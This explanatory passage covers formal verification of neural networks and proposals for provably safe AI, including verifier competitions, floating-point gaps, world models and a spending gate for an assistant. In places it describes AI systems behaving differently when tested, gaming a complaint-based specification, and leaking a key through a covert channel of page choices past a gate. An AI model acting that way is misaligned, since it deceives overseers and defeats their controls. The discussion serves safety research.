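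The proof takes about 1,200 lines and uses Rocq libraries for derivatives and continuity. The time of the peak involves a logarithm and can be irrational, which Marabou can't handle. Vehicle therefore uses rational bounds on the exponentials, and Rocq proves these bounds correct.

The theorem uses a simple model that treats the body as one volume of blood, and it assumes that each dose reaches its peak before the next one is due. The Rocq proof covers all positive rates at which a patient absorbs and eliminates the drug, provided the two rates differ. But Marabou checks the network only for specific rates, so it must be run again for a patient with different rates.

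A network that always chooses a dose of zero satisfies the specification, because the concentration then never rises above a safe starting value. A useful device would also need a theorem that patients receive enough of the drug to treat the infection.

### Real numbers and machine numbers

Many verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, although it runs in floating-point arithmetic. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 binary digits of precision, so from 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 onwards it can't represent every whole number. Consider

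```
y = ReLU(x + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴        for 0 ≤ x ≤ 1
```

In real arithmetic, y equals x, so a verifier can correctly prove that y = 1 at x = 1. But in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, x + 2²⁴ rounds to 2²⁴ for every x in this range, so y is always 0.

The order of operations matters too. Adding 1 to 2²⁴ and then subtracting 2²⁴ gives 0, but subtracting 2²⁴ from itself first and then adding 1 gives 1. Some graphics processor routines add numbers in an order that can vary between runs, so even a single machine may not compute a fixed function.

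As George and colleagues recount, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that an attacker can exploit numerical error to refute a robustness claim that a verifier has proved. In 2025, Szász and colleagues argued that a verifier can be sound for the real-valued network without being sound for the deployed one.

The competition faces the same gap. Its earlier rules accepted counterexamples that violated the stated conditions by no more than a small tolerance. Suppose the specification is "if x ≤ 1, then y ≤ 1" for a network that computes y = x. One verifier could prove it while another refuted it with an input slightly above 1, and the rules could count both answers as correct.

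The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to meet the input conditions exactly. The organisers compute the output with one fixed version of the ONNX software. If the output falls short of violating the property by at most 0.0001, the verifier that reported the counterexample still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against verifiers that reported a proof. As Ladner and colleagues acknowledge, this makes borderline verdicts repeatable, but they still depend on the software.

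VNN-LIB 2.0 lets users specify which arithmetic they mean. If a file declares its numbers as float32, the question is about 32-bit execution. If it declares them as real, as in the example above, the user allows the verifier to reason about real numbers and accepts that the answer may be wrong for the running network. Roy and colleagues chose this compromise because a strict rule would have excluded many existing verifiers.

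A verifier can also account for rounding by widening its bounds. The developers of PyRAT, which placed third in 2026, say its calculations are sound for floating-point numbers when it runs on an ordinary processor.

TorchLean includes a bit-level model of 32-bit arithmetic. George and colleagues proved that its core operations return the exact result after rounding, as long as no overflow or invalid value occurs. It is still an assumption that a physical processor behaves like the model. The model is also slow. One step of a neural-controller experiment took about 0.015 seconds in Python and 1,212 seconds with the Lean model, about 80,000 times as long.

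### How large the networks are

The competition is a good guide to what verifiers attempt. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, eight teams took part that year, with 25 benchmarks. In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 verifiers, and there were 30 benchmarks with 3,618 problems. Some of the benchmarks were these:

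| Task of the network | Parameters | Input numbers | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer a drone | 275 | 6 | The drone is stable |
| Classify small photographs with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The class stays the same if each color value changes by at most 1/255 |
| Predict the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | Robustness, monotonicity and output ranges |
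| Plan the operation of a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | The plan violates physical limits only slightly |
| Draw a road and estimate a distance | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | The estimate fits the requested distance |
| Classify large photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | The class stays the same if some or all of the pixels change slightly |

The organisers set these problems, and a verifier may fail on any of them. The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to their difficulty. The network that draws roads has up to 68 million parameters, but a verifier can split the ranges of its five inputs. The 18 problems for VGGNet-16 involve changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them, and verifiers have an average of 20 minutes per problem.

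Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are much harder to verify because they multiply computed values with one another and apply functions more complicated than ReLU. The benchmark's transformers have only two or three layers and use a simpler substitute for one standard component. These networks classify about 60% and 62% of test images correctly. The permitted change of 1/255 is a single step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Language models have billions of parameters, and the pedestrian problem would be worse in a specification for their answers.

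Some tools can handle larger networks by providing weaker guarantees. For example, NNV, which finished fifth, includes a sampling-based method whose guarantees are only probabilistic.

### Shorter proofs through understanding

Understanding how a network works might let people write shorter proofs about it, as it does for ordinary programs. Jason Gross and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained small transformers to return the largest number in a short list and proved lower bounds on their accuracy.

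One way to prove such a bound is by brute force, running the network on every possible input. For lists of four numbers between 0 and 63, that means 64⁴ = 16,777,216 runs. But the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000.

A shorter proof has to use knowledge about the network. If we can show that the network gives almost all its attention to the largest number in the list, it may be enough to bound how much any one smaller number can affect the answer. This requires checking at most 64² = 4,096 pairs, but the bound on accuracy becomes weaker because the proof assumes the worst-case effect every time.

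Gross and colleagues compared many proof strategies of this kind. Proofs that reflected the network's mechanism more faithfully gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was that a trained network follows its mechanism only approximately. The small deviations have no pattern that a short proof could use, so the proof has to allow for the worst case of each, and these allowances add up. Their proofs combine mathematical arguments with ordinary computation, so a proof assistant hasn't checked them in full.

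Wilson Wu and colleagues later applied the approach to networks with one hidden layer that had learned the multiplication table of a finite group. In both cases, people already knew the exact function the network was supposed to compute, which they don't for networks that handle photographs or conversations.

### Bounds on the error for new data

For photographs, labelled examples can take the place of a definition. A generalisation bound is an upper limit on a network's error rate on new examples, calculated from its error rate on known ones. In 2019, Alexander Bagnall and Gordon Stewart used Coq to prove such bounds, based on errors in training or test data.

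The simplest bound of this kind is for a network that someone fixed before drawing n test examples at random. For any margin ε,

```
probability that (true error rate > measured error rate + ε)  ≤  e^(−2nε²)
```

With 10,000 test images and ε = 0.0152, the right side is just under 1%. So if the network gets 3% of these images wrong, we can be 99% confident that its true error rate is at most about 4.5%. The argument doesn't use the network's parameters, so it works for a network of any size.

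The bound doesn't apply directly to the training data, because the network depends on them. It could have memorised every example. To allow for this, one can require the bound to hold for all networks that training could have produced, which multiplies the right side by their number. If k bits store the parameters, there are at most 2ᵏ such networks. With 60,000 training images and 99% confidence, the necessary margin is

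| Bits in the network's parameters | Margin ε |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 24 percentage points |
| 32 million (a million 32-bit parameters) | more than 1,300 percentage points |

An error rate can't exceed 100%, so the second bound is true but useless. Better bounds for large networks need stronger arguments or test data that wasn't used in training.

Robustness leaves open whether the labels are right. A generalisation bound addresses this, but only on average. A driverless car could miss every pedestrian at night and still have a low error rate if few test images show pedestrians at night. A verifier's theorem, by contrast, holds for every input in its set, even one an attacker has chosen.

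The generalisation bound also assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the old ones. Coq can check the mathematics that follows from this assumption, but not the assumption itself, which is about the world. If the manufacturer fits a different camera, or sells the car in a country with different roads, the error rate measured on the old examples no longer supports a bound for the new ones.

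## Whether such proofs can guarantee that an AI system is safe

The theorem about the car in a crosswind assumes that the wind changes by at most 1 per time step. A stronger gust could push the car off the road, and the proof would still be correct. Any theorem about what an AI system does to its surroundings depends on assumptions like this. Some researchers nevertheless believe that proofs can make even very capable AI systems safe. Their critics expect the assumptions to fail in the cases that matter most.

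### Putting the world into the theorem

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that safety-critical AI systems should come with a guarantee built from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier establishes something like this:

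```
in the world model W,
the probability that system A violates the specification is at most p
```

The car theorem already has this form. Its world model consists of two equations and the limits on wind and sensor error, its specification is that the car stays on the road, and p is 0.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't replace a guarantee of safety. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its precautions within a day of release. A system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10 and count only the top three levels as strong guarantees. These levels include proved bounds on the probability of failure, so that probability doesn't have to be 0.

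*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes a more radical plan. People would decide on the specifications, and AI would write programs with proofs that they meet them. Computers, drones and DNA synthesisers would run only programs that have such a proof. Neural networks would do the learning, but other tools would then turn what they had learned into ordinary code, so most of the final programs would not be neural networks. That conversion looks hard, since even the small transformers studied by Gross and colleagues followed their mechanisms only approximately.

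Tegmark and Omohundro call provably safe systems the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. Their argument uses Gödel's completeness theorem, which is distinct from his incompleteness theorems. Under the completeness theorem, a statement that holds in every mathematical structure satisfying certain axioms has a proof from those axioms. So if a safety property has no proof, some structure satisfies the axioms but violates the property, and a powerful adversary may find the violation.

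For an isolated computer with a complete description, the argument is right in principle, but a gigabyte of memory has 2^8,000,000,000 possible states, so the proof may be too hard to find. The argument is weaker when the axioms describe the outside world. The structure that violates the property may never occur in reality, and a proof from a false or incomplete description doesn't guarantee that the property actually holds. If the axioms describe a door and its lock but leave out the window, one can prove that nobody gets in without the key, even though someone could climb through the window.

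Alfonseca and colleagues drew on computability theory to argue the opposite, that nobody can ensure that a sufficiently complex AI never acts unsafely. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* objects to popular summaries that present this as ruling out safe AI in general. Such results show that no single procedure can classify every possible program correctly, but a developer needs a proof for only one program and can refuse to run the others.

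### How accurate the model has to be

The critics' best examples come from biology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an AI system that would verify that a given DNA sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a bound. Its world model would have to relate molecules to disease. Deriving this from physics would mean simulating a new virus inside a human body, perhaps for years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of a deliberately simple cell of about two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data on the body's starting state. When researchers at Google finished mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain in 2024, the data filled 1.4 petabytes. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* estimates that the proposal requires a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

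An earlier objection, which *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes from Ben Goertzel, is that a safety proof may become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. This objection seems less serious. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that present theories are accurate in the conditions where AI systems operate, and that a specification can require a system to stay within those conditions. But they concede that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells.

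They also reply that a guarantee can allow for errors in the model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, whatever has happened before. If a system is provably safe in the model for n steps, it is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 1/1,000,000 and one step per second, this gives

| Running time | Steps | Guaranteed probability of safety |
|---|---|---|
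| 1 hour | 3,600 | 99.6% |
| 1 day | 86,400 | 91.7% |
| 30 days | 2,592,000 | 7.5% |

The real probability may be much higher, since many errors in a model do no harm. Still, the bound shows why a model good enough for an hour may be useless for a month. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system only for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or shut down.

The proof doesn't supply ε, though. Someone has to estimate it from observations, and an adversary can make the estimate worthless by looking for situations in which the model is wrong. The AI system's own planning can have the same effect. Suppose the model wrongly classifies one plan in a million as safe. A plan picked at random is unlikely to be one of these, but a system that searches a billion plans for the most effective one has about a thousand of them to choose from, and some may look especially effective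 because they ignore a real danger. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey, also concludes that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe to plan with.

Another reply is that a model can allow for everything a person might do, rather than estimate what they will probably do. The verifier must then cover every case. Suppose a household robot takes one second to stop and travels 1 metre in that time, while people can move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. The gap between them can shrink by at most 4 metres before the robot stops. If the robot brakes whenever someone comes within 5 metres, it can't hit anyone while moving. A more cautious model is easier to trust because it assumes less about people, but it also makes the system less useful. A robot with this rule would hardly ever move in a small flat.

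Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't follow, because such a system needs accurate predictions for only one plan, whereas a safety proof needs a model that is accurate for every plan the system might choose. The system's own world model could also be a neural network that nobody can audit. They are more convincing when they point out that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that an explicit model lets other people dispute those beliefs.

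A deployed system can also compare its observations with the model and switch to a simple backup system when they disagree. This helps when the backup can still prevent harm, for example by braking a car, but it can't recall a message that an assistant has already sent. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models they can analyse formally, and correct those models as they go. This is a research plan, but it builds on partial results, such as methods for measuring how far a learned model deviates from its environment.

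### What counts as harm

Even with a perfect world model, someone would have to decide which outcomes to forbid. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, and people disagree about borderline cases. One could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to determine what a network believes. Misinformation is no easier to define, since a genuine photograph can mislead if someone posts it with the wrong date.

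A measurable substitute for safety may stop being a good measure of it once a system optimises for that substitute, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If the specification limits the number of complaints about bad advice, a chatbot can satisfy it by persuading people not to complain.

The natural response is to prove something narrower. For a DNA synthesiser, the choice might be between these requirements:

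```
harmless   it never makes a sequence that could hurt anyone
listed     it never makes a sequence on the list L
signed     it makes a sequence only if the authority K has signed it
```

The second and third don't mention the human body, and Dalrymple and colleagues consider a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens one of the easier goals. But a dangerous sequence may be missing from L, and K may sign one by mistake. The people who maintain the list or issue the signatures then have to answer the biological question. An owner might also replace the machine's control chip. Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that erases its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering, but they list a formal theory of tamper detection among the unsolved problems.

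A specification is sometimes easier to write for a whole system than for one of its components. Nobody can write down which images show a pedestrian, but a collision is easy to define from the positions of the car and the person. A proof that a driverless car avoids collisions then needs an assumption about how often the neural network that processes its camera images fails to detect people.

### An AI system that writes a parser

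A parser turns raw bytes into structured data. Take a simple format in which the first byte gives a length n and exactly n bytes of content follow. An AI system has to submit a parser together with a proof of three properties:

```
for every byte string b, parse(b) stops and reads nothing outside b
for every message m of at most 255 bytes, parse(encode(m)) = ok m
if parse(b) = ok m, then b = encode(m)
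```

The second property excludes a parser that rejects everything, and the third excludes one that accepts a length of 3 followed by five bytes. People can read the definition of `encode` in a minute. AI agents already prove much harder theorems about programs than these, as the work on xv6 showed. If the proof checker works correctly, nobody has to trust the system that wrote the parser.

The objections about biology and harm are weak for a message parser, because people invented the message format and can define it exactly. The theorem depends on the usual assumptions about the compiler and processor, and also on the programs that send the messages using the same format. If the parser is written in C, the specification must also forbid the parser from sending data elsewhere. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar example, translating C programs into Rust, where the world model covers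 only the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do.

However, the theorem is only about the parser. The same AI system may write a harmful program for a task that doesn't require a proof, and a correctly parsed message may order a fraudulent payment. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace work on AI safety. It also argues that developers who offered only such software instead of generally capable AI couldn't compete.

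### An assistant with network access

Now consider an assistant that reads its user's email, searches the web and places orders. It runs on a language model far too large for any neural network verifier. One can still put a small program, a gate, between the assistant and the network, and prove a theorem about the gate. For example, to limit spending to £50:

```
gate       forward request a only if spent + price(a) ≤ 50,
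           then add price(a) to spent
theorem    for every assistant A and every sequence of replies from the network,
           spent ≤ 50 at all times
```

The proof is an induction over the requests. At the start, spent is 0, and the gate never forwards a request that would take it above 50. The claim covers every assistant A, including one that tries to cheat, so the proof needs no information about the language model. This answers the objection that modern networks are too large to verify. Dalrymple and colleagues say more generally that their approach doesn't depend on how someone built the AI system, as long as a verifier has to approve its outputs.

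| Requirement | What one can prove about the gate | What stays an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Spend at most £50 | It blocks any request that would exceed the limit | The assistant has no other way out, and shops charge the stated price |
| Contact only approved sites | It checks the address of every request | Nobody has taken over an approved site |
| Send no email without permission | It waits for a confirmation | The user reads and understands the email |
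| Keep a cryptographic key secret | It never passes the key to the assistant | No other document contains the key |
| Harm nobody | Nothing, until someone defines harm | How people and computers elsewhere react |

The fourth requirement doesn't follow from the second. If the assistant may open any of 1,024 approved pages, its choice of page can convey 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Anyone who can observe the choices could learn a 256-bit key from 26 requests. Withholding the key is safer, but then the assistant can't do any task that needs it.

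The critics are right about the last requirement. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database, and a truthful email might lead its reader to a dangerous decision. To rule these out, a proof would need a world model that includes the code of every server the assistant can reach and the minds of the people it writes to. If the gate blocked every action, the theorem would be easy to prove, but the assistant would be useless. A developer can reduce the risk by permitting fewer actions, but the proof doesn't measure how much risk remains.

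### Who checks the specification

Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specification, with AI helping them complete it. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide which risks are acceptable, as it does for other dangerous industries, where regulators can challenge a developer's assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest that AI systems could propose specifications and find cases where two candidate specifications give different results.

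This checking is hard even for small programs, as CLEVER's faulty reference specifications showed. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't solve this problem. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Tegmark and Omohundro hoped in 2023 that AI would soon automate proofs about programs. Much of that has since happened, but it hasn't provided a definition of harm or a model of the human body.

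Someone also has to check that the computer is running the verified program, because a valid proof doesn't show this. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that proof certificates will help rivals cooperate even when they don't trust each other, much as inspections have supported nuclear treaties. But an inspector would need a way to tell which program a computer is running, and a person who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the computer at all. Ammann treats this check as an open problem and points to research on secure hardware and on proofs that reveal no confidential data.

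### Demonstrations and plans

The largest plans have been scaled back. In 2024, the British research funding agency ARIA started Safeguarded AI, a programme to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would limit the risks of other AI agents. The gatekeeper was meant to come with guarantees like those expected of nuclear power and passenger aviation. ARIA later decided to stop the machine-learning part of the programme. In an interview published in November 2025, it explained that many of the desired capabilities now seemed likely to arrive without the programme (ARIA, 2025).

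Ammann, who now directs the programme, set out its new plan in May 2026. The programme moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for writing, storing and checking formal models and proofs. She thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. Its first applications are in cybersecurity, where specifications are easier to write than for most human affairs.

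Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, as an existing demonstration. Its verified components, including the seL4 microkernel, withstood sustained attacks by security experts on real systems, among them a manned helicopter. This is strong evidence that proofs can make software harder to hack, but it doesn't prove that the helicopter flies safely.

Other examples have similar limits. Before the rover Perseverance landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal tool to check the logic of its landing navigation system, but nobody proved that the landing would succeed. In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues verified part of ACAS X, which tells pilots how to avoid a collision. Their proof came closer to covering physical behavior, but it assumes that the aircraft respond to the instructions as expected.

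ARIA lists power grids, transport networks, medical devices and climate models as possible later applications. The verified household robots, medical advisers and DNA screening that Dalrymple and colleagues describe are also proposals. When Ammann wrote, ARIA had committed all the programme's money for tools but not all its money for applications. The programme ends in late 2027, and she expects its most important uses to come afterwards, from other developers. AI agents are supposed to do most of the work, and she lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.
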